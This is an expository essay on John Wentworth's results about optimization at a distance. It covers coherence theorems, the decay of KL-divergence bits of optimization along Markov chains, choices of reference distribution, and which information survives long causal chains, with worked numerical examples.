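In May 2022 Wentworth promised a post within the next few weeks showing that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not. The rest of his series covers the loss of optimization over a distance, the measuring stick, distributed decisions and general-purpose search, but does not include this proof. The closest thing to it appeared two years later in a pair of essays about decisions over time.

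*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (April 2024) uses a game with whole numbers from 0 to 99. On each of ten turns, the player applies one of four operations to the current number, and only the final number earns points. Let $V(n, t)$ be the best final score a player can still reach from the number $n$ at time $t$. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so

$$V(23, 5) = \max\{V(23, 6),\, V(25, 6),\, V(22, 6),\, V(70, 6)\}$$

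This equation holds however the final numbers are scored, because it depends only on which moves the game allows. An observer with a player's table of values can therefore check it without knowing the player's goal. If the equations fail, the table is wrong for every way of scoring the final number.

The test works only if points along the way are not allowed. Wentworth showed in a comment that a suitable reward for each step can produce any table of values at all. For a step from $n$ to $n'$ at time $t$, one can set the reward to

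$$V(n, t) - V(n', t+1)$$

and every equation then balances.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (August 2024) drops the table of values and considers only the *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. The agent observes the full state of the world, the result of each action is certain, and utility depends only on the state at a final time $T$. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if the utility is constant.

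The proof uses inconsistent choices. Suppose the agent could move to either $A$ or $B$ from each of two situations, and it moves to $A$ from one and to $B$ from the other. If the policy is optimal, $A$ must be worth at least as much as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $A$, so they are worth the same. The worth of each is the utility of the final state that the policy reaches from it, so those two final states must have equal utility.

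Each inconsistency gives an equation of this kind. If the equations together connect all the final states, the utility is constant. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups, and the policy's remaining choices never rank these groups in a circle, since a circle would have merged them. The groups can therefore be put in order, and using each group's position as its utility gives a non-constant utility for which the policy is optimal.

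For example, suppose a visitor finds a lamp in one of three colours and may leave it or change it to either of the others, after which nobody touches it. A policy assigns a final colour to each colour the visitor might find, so there are $3^3 = 27$ policies. "Always make it green" fits a preference for green. "Leave it as it is" is one of six policies that end in a different colour for each starting colour. These six fit no preference, because each of them chooses every colour over the other two in one of the three cases. Each of the other 21 fits some utility that isn't constant.

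The theorem establishes part of what Wentworth promised: some policies cannot be aimed at any final state. But the number of steps matters less than the title of the original essay suggests. In Wentworth's simplest example, every state is reachable at every step, so only the last move affects the outcome. The restriction on policies comes from letting utility depend only on the final state, just as the restriction on the operator came from letting utility depend only on the lamp.

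The restriction also disappears if the final state records everything. As one commenter observed, if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same end, any behaviour is consistent with wanting to reach the state it led to. The display that shows all three switches is an example. An observer who sees only one run of the world has a similar problem, because applying the theorem requires knowing what the policy would have done from other starting points.

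Another commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* doubted that coherence theorems give any reason to fear capable AI, because every system fits some utility function, however unnatural. Wentworth answered that the utility functions that fit an arbitrary system are usually short-sighted and depend on details close to the system, whereas a system that carries out long-term plans has to behave as if it maximizes a utility over distant things. The commenter later doubted that anything is an optimizer in itself, because one can find any system's effects on some distant region and describe the world so that exactly those effects count as the target. On this view, an AI is frightening to the extent that the description that makes it an optimizer resembles the terms in which people think.

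The commenter is right that some description always fits a single run. The claim is too strong across many starting points, because the policy "leave it as it is" fits only a constant utility over the final colour. But many other policies do fit a non-constant utility, and the theorem gives no reason to consider one utility more natural than another.

Wentworth's theorem also doesn't show that capable agents must maximize utility. It only sorts policies by whether they fit a goal about the final state. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited establishes that an agent who fails to maximize expected utility is liable to choose options that are worse on every count. Wentworth's theorem doesn't depend on that claim. An agent can also plan ahead without its policy fitting a goal about the final state. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gave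 the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity at all times. No utility function over Bob's final bank balance explains everything he does.

Wentworth expects the result to survive small departures from optimality. If a policy is only nearly optimal, an inconsistent choice shows that two states are worth nearly the same, instead of exactly the same. But he says that uncertainty about the current state breaks the proof, because the agent doesn't know which state it is choosing from and the values of earlier states no longer make sense. Almost every agent that steers something far away has this uncertainty, including someone planning a party for next month.

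## How much optimization reaches a distant target

A goal about a distant outcome does not give an agent power over it. The host of next month's party controls the wording of the invitations, but after that the result depends on the post, the guests' memories and the trains. Wentworth proved that in a chain of layers, the bits of optimization applied to one layer are never more than the bits applied to the layer before it. So an optimizer can't apply more bits of optimization to anything further along the chain than it applies to its own outputs.

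### The theorem and its proof

Write $P$ for the probabilities with the optimizer and $Q$ for the reference distribution. The optimizer's output is $M_0$, and the layers $M_1, M_2, \dots$ lead away from it in a Markov chain. Only the optimizer differs between the two worlds, so each channel is the same in both:

$$P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i) = Q(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

Under these conditions,

$$D(P(M_{i+1}) \,\|\, Q(M_{i+1})) \le D(P(M_i) \,\|\, Q(M_i))$$

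The proof uses the *chain rule* for KL divergence, which splits the divergence for a pair of variables into two parts:

$$D(P(X,Y) \,\|\, Q(X,Y)) = D(P(X) \,\|\, Q(X)) + D(P(Y \mid X) \,\|\, Q(Y \mid X))$$

The second part compares the two distributions of $Y$ for each value of $X$ and averages over those values, weighting each by its probability under $P$. One can think of a divergence as the average extra surprise of a person who expects $Q$ in a world that follows $P$. The chain rule means that the total extra surprise is the same whether this person learns $X$ or $Y$ first.

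Suppose they learn about two neighbouring layers, starting with the one closer to the optimizer. Since the channel is the same in both worlds, the second layer holds no extra surprise once they know the first:

$$D(P(M_i, M_{i+1}) \,\|\, Q(M_i, M_{i+1})) = D(P(M_i) \,\|\, Q(M_i)) + 0$$

Now suppose they start with the layer further out:

$$D(P(M_i, M_{i+1}) \,\|\, Q(M_i, M_{i+1})) = D(P(M_{i+1}) \,\|\, Q(M_{i+1})) + D(P(M_i \mid M_{i+1}) \,\|\, Q(M_i \mid M_{i+1}))$$

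Both expansions have the same total, and a divergence is never negative, so the term for $M_{i+1}$ is at most the term for $M_i$. This proves the theorem.

The proof also gives the size of the loss, which is the last term of the second expansion. This term measures how badly someone would do if they used the reference world's odds to infer the inner layer from the outer one. If the outer layer always reveals the inner one exactly, they make no mistakes and no bits are lost.

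Leon Lang, who had raised the case of the laser, pointed out that this result is in the standard textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. Wentworth replied that he had assumed someone had already proved it, but hadn't expected the proof to be in a book he owned.

Cover (1994), in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, gives the same proof and explains the link. He asks which random processes have an entropy that never falls. Among Markov chains with finitely many states, only those whose equilibrium is uniform have this property from every starting point. But the divergence between two distributions that pass through the same chain never grows, whatever the equilibrium is. If the reference distribution is uniform over $m$ states, the two statements agree, because

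$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \log_2 m - H(P)$$

so a falling divergence is a rising entropy. Lang's everyday version was that rooms don't remain tidy.

### Ten unreliable clerks

In the row of clerks who each miscopy one bit in ten, the optimizer sets the first entry to 0, and a fair coin sets it in the reference world. The chance that an entry is 0 starts at 1, and each copying step shrinks its lead over one half by a factor of 0.8. After $n$ steps it is

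$$P(M_n = 0) = \tfrac12 (1 + 0.8^n)$$

All the reference distributions are uniform over two states, so the bits of optimization are 1 minus the entropy of the entry.

| Copying steps | Chance of a 0 | Bits of optimization | Ceiling at 0.64 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.320 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

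The first step loses 0.469 bits. The formula for the loss gives the same figure. Someone who sees the second entry and reasons by the reference odds thinks there is a 90% chance that the first entry matches it. In fact the first entry is always 0, so they are right to trust a 0 and wrong to trust a 1, and their average extra surprise is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} = 0.469$$

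After ten steps, almost none of the optimization remains. An observer would need the eleventh entries of about 1,200 rows to get evidence of the optimizer as strong as the first entries of ten rows would give.

Wentworth's theorem would be just as true if nothing were lost at all. A *strong data-processing inequality* adds a minimum rate of loss. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey these results, in which each channel has a factor $\eta$ such that

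$$D(P(M_{i+1}) \,\|\, Q(M_{i+1})) \le \eta \, D(P(M_i) \,\|\, Q(M_i))$$

for every choice of $P$ and $Q$. For a channel that flips a bit with probability $\delta$, the factor is $(1 - 2\delta)^2$, which is 0.64 for the clerks. After $n$ steps, at most $0.64^n$ of the original bits remain, and the last column of the table lists this ceiling. The actual loss in the first step is greater than the inequality requires, since only 53% gets through. The steps further out come closer to the limit, and between the ninth and the tenth the share is 63.9%. Once the lead over one half is small, the divergence is nearly proportional to the square of the lead, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

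Drawing the layers differently doesn't change this upper limit. If a record lists only every second clerk, there are half as many steps, but each has a factor of $0.64^2$, or about 0.41.

### More than one route

Influence usually travels along more than one path. Polyanskiy and Wu therefore extend the inequality to any causal graph without cycles, using a method they trace to Evans and Schulman's work on circuits built from noisy parts. Suppose each variable after the source is deleted at random with probability $1 - \eta$, using that variable's own $\eta$. The share of the bits that reaches the target is at most the probability that an unbroken route from the source to the target remains. In a single row of $n$ clerks, a route remains only if every clerk survives, which gives $\eta^n$ again.

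Suppose two clerks copy the optimizer's entry independently and the target is the pair of copies. The chance that at least one route survives is $1 - 0.36^2 = 0.87$. The pair actually receives 0.742 bits, compared with 0.531 for one clerk. With ten clerks the ceiling is above 0.9999. This is why it helps for the host to send the date by letter and email and also mention it on the phone. Repetition can bring the total close to what the host put in, but not above it, because the theorem applies to the copies taken together as one layer.

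Some channels have no factor below 1. Polyanskiy and Wu mention a channel that adds Gaussian noise to a number whose average square is limited. Information still shrinks there, but no fixed factor below 1 limits how much survives for every input. The factor is also 1 if some pair of inputs can never lead to the same output. If the clerks often miscopy the bit but never confuse red ink with blue, an optimizer that chooses the ink can perfectly control the colour of the last entry. How much survives therefore depends on which features of the world the optimizer uses, because some kinds of information last much longer than others.

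### What a layer has to block

The theorem holds only if the layers do what the proof requires of them, and a picture of a graph can be misleading about this. Lang noticed that in Wentworth's diagram some arrows ran from later layers back to earlier ones. He gave an extreme case, in which the numbering is out of order:

$$M_0 \to M_2 \to M_1$$

With the clerks' error rate, optimization increases from 0.320 bits at layer 1 ($M_1$) to 0.531 bits at layer 2 ($M_2$).

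The proof fails at the claim that both worlds share a channel. In the reference world, the probability that $M_2 = 0$ given $M_1 = 0$ is 0.9. With the optimizer it is 0.988, because $M_2$ was probably 0 even before conditioning on $M_1$.

Wentworth doubted that the direction of the arrows mattered. A chain can describe the same probabilities with every arrow reversed, and he expected that nested Markov blankets could always be written as a chain leading outwards. Another commenter warned that direction does matter where two arrows point into the same variable, as in $M_0 \to M_1 \leftarrow M_2$, for the same reason that burglaries and earthquakes become dependent once we know that an alarm either could set off has rung.

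Wentworth is right about each world on its own, but the theorem compares two worlds, and reversing the arrows gives them different channels. Cover discusses the same mistake in physics. A Markov chain run backwards is still a Markov chain, but running the proof in reverse doesn't show that divergence grows, because the two reversed processes no longer share their transition probabilities.

Lang suggested requiring every variable in one layer to come after every variable in the layer before it. This handles his example, but order alone isn't enough. Suppose the optimizer also phones the fifth clerk and has that clerk write a 0 without looking at the previous ledger. All the arrows still run forwards, yet the fifth entry now has 1 bit of optimization and the fourth has 0.125. The fourth ledger is not a complete layer, because the phone call bypasses it. To block every path from the optimizer,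 the fourth layer has to include the phone call too.

A related problem is that when an optimizer observes the world before acting, the world affects $M_0$ too, so the bound needs restating for this case.

### Other optimizers along the way

When asked whether the theorem assumes that all the optimization happens at the optimizer, Wentworth answered that it assumes any difference between the two worlds comes from the optimizer. Other people and machines further along the chain may pursue their own goals, as long as they would respond the same way in the reference world.

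For this reason, the measure can be zero even when the target ends up exactly where the optimizer wanted it. For example, the optimizer may want the fifth entry to be 0 when the fifth clerk always writes 0, whatever the fourth has written. The entry is then 0 in both worlds, so the divergence there is zero.

The commenter offered a harder case from file compression. A program that clears junk out of a file may let a later program compress it much better, so the first program seems to cause optimization at a later step. Another commenter replied that bits of divergence don't measure file size. Suppose a file contains a random English word, and a program replaces it with the single character "0". After compression, this saves a few bytes at most. But "0" is not an English word, so it never appears in the reference world, and the divergence is infinite. The clean-up program doesn't break the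 theorem, since its effect on the compressed file can't involve more bits than its effect on the uncompressed one.

Lang also worried about actions that change how another agent works. If the optimizer bribes a clerk to copy more carefully, the channel through that clerk seems to differ between the two worlds. Treating the bribe as part of the message repairs this. The layer then records the clerk's attitude along with the entry, and the rule for how a bribed or an unbribed clerk copies is the same in both worlds. This makes the layers larger, sometimes much larger, because they must include everything in the surroundings that the optimizer might alter. It is less clear what to do if an action changes which variables exist. Lang's example was a bacterium that may or may not divide. A layer that describes the whole state of a region would cover both possibilities, but it would no longer have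 a variable for each bacterium.

### The player who presses nothing

The theorem works for any reference distribution, so it can't tell us which one to use. One commenter tested their understanding on an online game that accepts about 10,000 binary inputs a second, one for each key that is or isn't down. A player with an hour to spare wants to do something spectacular, such as making every character in the game fall over dead at once. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the player sends 36 million bits. The commenter concluded that the event must have had a chance of at least

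$$2^{-36{,}000{,}000}$$

of happening anyway, or else the player could not have made it likely even by playing perfectly. Wentworth agreed that this was the right intuition.

Two others objected that the calculation assumes a reference world with random key presses, when the natural default is that nobody presses anything. Under that default, even a single key press has reference probability zero, so the divergence at the keyboard is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. One of them added that the random reference makes the result trivial. If every sequence of presses has some probability $p$ of happening by chance, then whatever the chosen sequence leads to also had at least probability $p$.

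The objection is correct for the keyboard, but the theorem applies between any two layers, so the bound can start from a later one. Suppose the first entry in the row of clerks is always 1 by default, and the optimizer writes 0. The divergence is infinite at the first entry. After one copying step it is 2.54 bits, because a careless clerk sometimes writes 0 by accident, and after ten steps it is 0.033 bits. Noise anywhere along the route may make the divergence finite, and the bound is useful from that point on. If a game registers every key press perfectly, the divergence is still infinite after that step.

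The charge of triviality also has some force. When a player always presses the same keys and gets the same result, one line of reasoning is enough. Uncertain results require the chain rule, and for them the shorthand "you can't reach anything less likely than this" is too strong. For example, an optimizer might choose one particular output out of a million equally likely ones half the time, and otherwise behave like the reference world. It applies only about 9 bits on average, yet half the time it hits a one-in-a-million target, which is worth 20 bits. The number of bits limits which events an optimizer can make certain, but for events it only makes likely, the limit is on the average.

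In one of several attempts to choose a better default, a commenter proposed modelling the inputs of an "instinctual" player who isn't trying to achieve anything, perhaps by imitating the short sequences of key presses that are common across the game. Even a plausible default can give strange results. If the default player presses each key with a probability of one in a thousand at each opportunity, then pressing nothing for an hour counts as about 52,000 bits of optimization, because the default player would be very unlikely to do that.

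Wentworth suggested different reference distributions for different optimizers. For a trained neural network, one could use the outputs of a randomly initialized network, and for a program that searches for good answers, one could use the first answers it tries. He considered the question of where the reference distribution comes from outside the scope of his work. He thought it was much the same as the question of where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from.

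Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* were less willing to set aside the choice of default. One argued that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and any measure that reflects this must already include how likely a taco is in each place. Another objected to measuring optimization by surprise, because nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knows everything. This objection doesn't apply when the reference world comes from replacing the optimizer's outputs, because the replacement changes the world rather than the observer's knowledge. A person who knows exactly what the player will do can still ask what would have happened with random key presses.

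The first objection stands, and the best one can do is choose a reference that suits the question. Random presses work for asking how much anyone could do through this keyboard, while an idle keyboard works for asking what difference this player made. Neither is the true default, so a number of bits means little unless the reference is stated with it. Constructing the reference also requires knowing which outputs to replace, so one must locate the optimizer before counting bits.

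### Moving without narrowing

Lang had two more complaints about the divergence. The first is that it isn't symmetric, so swapping the two worlds changes the number of bits. One copying step from the optimizer, for example, the divergence is 0.531 bits in the usual direction and 0.737 in the other. The theorem still holds in both directions, because the proof also works with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged. *Notes on the KL-divergence between a Markov chain and its equilibrium distribution* (Murray and Salakhutdinov, 2008) likewise shows that the divergence between a chain and its equilibrium never increases, "either way around".

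His other complaint was that a distribution can score many bits without becoming any narrower. Take a quantity that follows a bell curve and shift the curve sideways by three standard deviations, leaving its shape alone. The divergence is

$$\frac{3^2}{2 \ln 2} \approx 6.5 \text{ bits}$$

and a shift of ten standard deviations gives 72. The entropy hasn't changed, and the quantity is as unpredictable as it was before. Lang didn't think of this as optimization, since the number of likely states stays the same. He suggested always using a uniform reference, so that the bits would measure only how concentrated the result is.

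His remedy causes a problem further along the chain. Suppose a biased clerk copies every 0 correctly but turns half of the 1s into 0s. If the first entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the second is 0 three times out of four. The optimization measured against a uniform reference at both layers then rises from 0 to 0.189 bits, even though nobody has optimized anything. Cover uses the same kind of example to show that entropy can fall in a Markov chain. The theorem holds only if the reference also passes through the channels, and the reference then stops being uniform unless the channels preserve uniformity.

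The shifted curve is also less of a problem than it first seems. Almost all of its probability now lies on outcomes that would be rare in the reference world, which is what optimization means here. A heating system that keeps a house around 20 °C in an arctic winter has achieved something even if the temperature indoors varies as much as it does outdoors. But as with the shaken marble, the number doesn't depend on whether anybody wanted the change, so a house fire would also count as many bits of optimization.

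A companion result by Wentworth brings in what somebody wants, by measuring against a goal instead of a default. In an efficient code, common outcomes get short descriptions, and an outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2 (1/p)$ bits. Given a utility function $u$ over finitely many outcomes, one can define a model $R$ in which better outcomes are more probable:

$$R(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x 2^{u(x)}$$

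Describing $x$ under this model takes $\log_2 Z - u(x)$ bits. Each extra unit of expected utility therefore shortens the expected description by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length.

For example, suppose a visitor to a lamp with three colours assigns a utility of 2 to green and 1 to red or blue. Then $Z = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8$, green takes 1 bit to describe, and each of the others takes 2. Making the lamp green for certain gives a utility of 2 and a description of 1 bit. Tossing a coin between green and red gives 1.5 of each. The expected length also splits into two meaningful parts, the entropy of the outcome and its divergence from $R$:

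$$E\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{R(X)}\right] = H(X) + D(P \,\|\, R)$$

If the optimizer can't change the entropy, it can only make the world look more like $R$. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum $Z$ may be infinite, in which case Wentworth uses only differences between description lengths.

This is an elegant way to restate a goal, but the resulting bits don't measure optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the change from utility to description length only shifts the utility function by a constant. Doubling the visitor's utilities from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 leaves the visitor's preferences unchanged, but it doubles the gap between certain green and the coin toss from half a bit to one bit. The model $R$ also contains no information about what would have happened without the visitor. A theorem about how far influence travels needs that information, so it needs $Q$.

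### A few lines of code

Some actions seem to produce more optimization at a distance than the actor put in. A commenter imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where they start a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which then optimizes every aspect of the world. The sender has exerted little optimization, since the chance of typing those lines at random isn't all that small, but the effect on the world is enormous.

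Suppose the message is 1,000 bits long and the reference world has a random message in its place. Then the sender has applied 1,000 bits of optimization, and by the theorem the transformed world had a reference probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. That is far higher than the chance of getting such an orderly world by arranging matter at random, because the reference world already contains the machinery that carries out most of the transformation, including a server ready to run whatever arrives. A random message would match the sender's with probability $2^{-1000}$, and the same transformation would follow.

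*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compares this kind of amplification to a stoker who keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. The stoker's muscles supply only a little of the energy, and the coal supplies the rest. To show that selection can be amplified in the same way, Ashby imagined needing a plumber and knowing of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection, but it leads a secretary to pick out Green's number from the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

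The two figures use different baselines. The 15.6 bits compare the secretary with someone who dials at random. Measuring the caller's influence requires a reference world that keeps the secretary and replaces only the caller's choice, say with a coin toss. Green's phone rings half the time in that world, so the caller has applied 1 bit of optimization to it, as the theorem requires.

Wentworth accepted the server example but replied that the sender can't pick a specific goal for the AI without using more bits. The caller is in the same position. One bit is enough to choose between Brown and Green, but choosing anyone in the 50,000-person directory takes 15.6 bits. In general, a message of $k$ bits can select among at most $2^k$ futures, however powerful the machinery that receives it. If the sender knows only one short program that starts the AI, they can't choose a goal other than the one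 that comes with that program.

How reassuring this is depends on how many more bits a goal would take, which may be very few. Ashby imagined giving a problem-solving machine three conditions for a society: fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. If each threshold could take a thousand values, choosing all three would take about 30 bits. The machine would have the vastly harder job of finding an organization of society that meets them. Ashby's Homeostat, a device that restores four needles to their central positions after a disturbance, was a small working example. Ashby supplied the condition and about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, and the machine tried them until one worked.

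Stating a goal can take far fewer bits than achieving it, provided that the receiving machine accepts goals in a compact form. A hundred typed characters at eight bits each make 800 bits, enough to distinguish more goals than anyone could list. The theorem still limits the sender to $2^{800}$ futures, but it doesn't limit how different those futures are or how much any of them matters.

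## What information survives over a distance

An 800-bit message can select among $2^{800}$ futures only if all of it gets through. Over a long route, some features usually survive and others don't. The clerks, for example, often miscopy a bit but never confuse red ink with blue. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is about which features can survive. The name comes from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. A player who can't tell whether the word was "dish" or "fish" has lost only a little information. But small losses add up, and by the end of the line the message is usually nonsense, although its length may still be about right.

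### Why the losses have to stop

Take a Markov chain of layers that starts at a source $M_0$. The *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, states that no layer reveals more about the source than the layer before it:

$$I(M_0; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0; M_n)$$

This is close kin to the theorem about bits of optimization. Suppose that in the reference world $M_0$ takes its values at random, and that an optimizer sets it to some value $m$ instead. The mutual information is then the number of bits of optimization that reach $M_n$, averaged over the values $m$ according to how often each occurs in the reference world:

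$$I(M_0; M_n) = \sum_m P(m)\, D(P(M_n \mid M_0 = m) \,\|\, P(M_n))$$

If it is close to zero, an optimizer who sets $M_0$ to a typical value has almost no effect on $M_n$.

Mutual information can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so if it is finite at the start, it converges to a limit. The total loss can't exceed the starting amount. If the source has 3 bits of entropy, at most 30 steps can lose a tenth of a bit or more, and at most 3,000 can lose a thousandth of a bit or more. The limit may be zero, in which case all the information is lost in the limit. But if the limit is above zero, the later steps must conserve the remaining information almost perfectly.

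### What neighbouring layers agree on

Wentworth next claims that information can pass perfectly from one layer to the next only through a *deterministic constraint*, a quantity that one can compute from either layer with the same result. His proof covers the case in which a step loses no information.

Suppose that Ann sees layer $M_n$ and Ben sees the next layer, $M_{n+1}$. Each works out how probable every value of the source is. Write $f_n(M_n)$ for Ann's list of probabilities and $f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$ for Ben's. If Ann now also looks at Ben's layer, her list doesn't change, because in a Markov chain Ben's layer depends on the source only through hers. If Ben looks at Ann's layer, he usually learns something, and the amount is exactly what the step lost:

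$$I(M_0; M_n \mid M_{n+1}) = I(M_0; M_n) - I(M_0; M_{n+1})$$

If the step lost nothing, Ben's list doesn't change either. Ann and Ben have now seen the same two layers, so their lists must be identical. Neither of them changed anything, so the lists were identical from the start:

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

This is the deterministic constraint, and it carries all of the conserved information because Ann's list contains everything that her layer reveals about the source. Conversely, if two layers share such a quantity, and each reveals something about the source only through it, the step between them loses no information about the source.

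The constraint doesn't have to be a list of probabilities, because distinct labels for the lists work as well. Far along the row of clerks, someone who sees a red or blue entry is sure that the first entry was the same color but has almost no idea which bit it was. The labels "red" and "blue" can therefore stand for the two lists.

The functions $f_n$ may also differ from layer to layer. If every clerk always swaps the colours, red in the fourth ledger means the same as blue in the fifth. When there are finitely many possible entries and every clerk follows the same rule, the only facts that can survive forever are which group of entries the row has entered and can never leave, and the row's position in a cycle, such as the alternation of colours.

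### The toaster and the box of gas

Wentworth applies the theorem to a thermometer that stands some way from a toaster. The toaster's temperature is the source, and each shell of air around the toaster is a layer. The air gets cooler with distance, but this doesn't lose any information, because someone who knows how quickly it cools can correct for it. Small, unpredictable air currents do cause information to be lost.

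If the toaster has been on long enough for the air temperatures to stop changing, the same amount of heat flows out through every shell. One can calculate this flow from the state of any shell, using a different formula for each, and a hotter toaster produces a larger flow. The flow is therefore the kind of constraint the theorem describes. But it is a property of a whole shell, and the thermometer measures only one point. Under the theorem, information can survive even if no single distant instrument could detect it.

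In a sealed box of gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Collisions between the molecules are chaotic and quickly amplify any uncertainty about them, including quantum uncertainty. The gas's energy, volume and number of molecules stay the same, so they can carry information for a long time. Physicists describe a gas by these quantities, or by others that follow from them, such as temperature and pressure. If somebody discovered another conserved quantity, Wentworth would add it to the list of quantities that carry information.

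Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had worked on similar ideas, used the same example to show how little extra intelligence would help. With nearly perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power, someone could predict the velocity of molecule number 57 after a long time. Anyone with much less can only give the standard distribution of velocities for a gas with that energy, and being a little smarter doesn't improve the prediction.

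The same limit applies to steering. Someone who wants to affect what the gas is like tomorrow can heat the box or let in more gas today. They could also nudge a few molecules, but they couldn't predict what difference the nudge would make.

### Common variables and perfect transmission

In 1973, before Wentworth's theorem, Péter Gács and János Körner defined the *common information* of two variables as the entropy of the most informative variable that you can compute exactly from either one alone. If you draw a line between each value of one variable and every value of the other that can occur with it, the connected values form clusters. This *common variable* tells you which cluster the observed values are in.

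Suppose two neighbouring ledgers each record a bit in coloured ink. A red 0 in one can occur with a red 0 or a red 1 in the other, but never with a blue entry, so the entries form two clusters, red and blue. If the colours are equally likely, the common information is 1 bit, which is the colour. The mutual information is 1.531 bits, because the second ledger also gives some information about the bit in the first, but only the 1 bit of common information survives over a distance.

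Common information is very sensitive to rare errors. Suppose the clerks confuse the inks once in a million copies. Every entry can then occur with every other, so there is only one cluster, and the common information drops from 1 bit to zero, while the mutual information falls by only about 0.00002 bits. *Natural latents*, from Wentworth's later work on abstraction, are less sensitive because their definition allows for small errors.

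Shannon's *zero-error capacity* (1956) is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit messages with no errors at all. If a channel sometimes turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, its zero-error capacity is zero, however rare the mistakes are. The sender can choose which inputs to use, though, and can avoid any that the receiver might confuse with each other.

Suppose each entry is a letter from A to E, and each clerk either copies it correctly or writes the next letter, with A following E. An optimizer who uses only A and C can send one bit to the next clerk without error, because an A arrives as A or B and a C arrives as C or D. After a second clerk, however, an A may have become a C. After many clerks, the five letters are about equally likely whatever the optimizer wrote, so the bit is lost.

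The bit survives if the clerks also repair the entry. Suppose each clerk changes a B back to A and a D back to C, then makes a copy that may slip to the next letter. The distinction between A and C then lasts forever, because every entry a clerk receives could have come from only one of them. The information that survives a long route therefore depends on what the layers do to the message as well as on how the sender encodes it.

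A commenter on the essay thought that error correction posed a problem for the theorem, because information can seem to be missing from some layers and then return. For example, someone who mishears a remark can ask about it a week later, and a person who forgets an insight may have it again and then write a book. The theorem still holds in these cases, but it is easy to draw the layers too narrowly. A layer has to block every path, so it must include the speaker's memory, which held the remark all week. Similarly, if the same evidence leads to the insight again, the layers in between must include that evidence.

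### Copies that become reliable together

The proof of the constraint assumed that a step loses no information. In a real chain, the losses may approach zero without reaching it, which Wentworth calls the theorem's big loophole. The constraint then has to hold only in the limit, and information can survive even if no two neighbouring layers share an exact quantity.

In his example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, and throws the old one away. They then cut two pieces to match each of the new ones, and so on, so there are $2^n$ strings after $n$ rounds. Each cut adds a random error, independent of the others, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. No string ever matches its parent exactly. But the average length in one round gets closer and closer to the average in the next, because the errors within a round partly cancel. The errors in round $k$ add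 a variance of $\sigma^2/2^k$ to the average, so after $n$ rounds the average differs from the original length with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac1{2^n}} = \sigma \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{2^n}}$$

The error in the average therefore never exceeds $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is a millimetre, the average of all 1,024 strings from the tenth round is about as accurate as a single copy of the original. Any one of those strings has an error of $\sqrt{10}$ millimetres, or about 3.2, and the error of a single string grows with each round.

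Wentworth suspected that every constraint that appears only in the limit involves averaging of this sort, but said he didn't know. A row of increasingly careful clerks, each copying a bit from the one before, seems to be a counterexample. Suppose the first clerk miscopies the bit one time in ten, the second one time in a hundred, the third one time in a thousand, and so on. Nothing is averaged and every clerk can make a mistake, yet even the most distant copy matches the original bit with a probability of about 0.89, so about half a bit of information survives at any distance.

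### Two successors for every clerk

The same copying can also rescue a single bit. In the original row of clerks, everything is eventually lost. Now suppose that two new clerks copy each entry, each still making a mistake one time in ten. The layers form a tree, with $2^n$ entries after $n$ steps. William Evans, Claire Kenyon, Yuval Peres and Leonard Schulman studied this process, which probability theorists call *broadcasting on a tree*, in a paper of 2000. If every entry has $b$ successors and each copy is wrong with probability $\delta$, some information about the first entry survives at any distance exactly when

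$$b\,(1 - 2\delta)^2 > 1$$

For the clerks, this is $2 \times 0.64 = 1.28$, so information survives. A single row has $b = 1$, which gives 0.64.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose we count each 0 as $+1$ and each 1 as $-1$, and add up a layer. If the first entry is 0, each of the $2^n$ entries $n$ steps later has an expected value of $0.8^n$, so the expected total is $1.6^n$. The total also varies randomly, and this scatter grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ with each step, because the number of entries doubles. The expected total grows faster than that, so the first entry remains detectable. If errors occurred 15% of the time, the expected total would grow by a factor of only 1.4 per step, and the scatter would hide it.

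Mistakes close to the source do the most damage, because all later copies inherit them. At an error rate of 15%, the twentieth layer has more than a million entries, but they are much less useful than a million independent copies. Evans and colleagues showed that a cleverer way of reading the layer doesn't help below the threshold.

Above the threshold, a substantial amount of information survives. With the 10% error rate, the scatter settles at about 1.13 times the expected total, so someone who knows only the number of 0s and 1s in a layer, however distant, can guess the first entry correctly at least 71% of the time. At least 0.14 bits therefore survive. Polyanskiy and Wu's bound, which uses the probability that an unbroken route remains, gives an upper limit of 0.68 bits.

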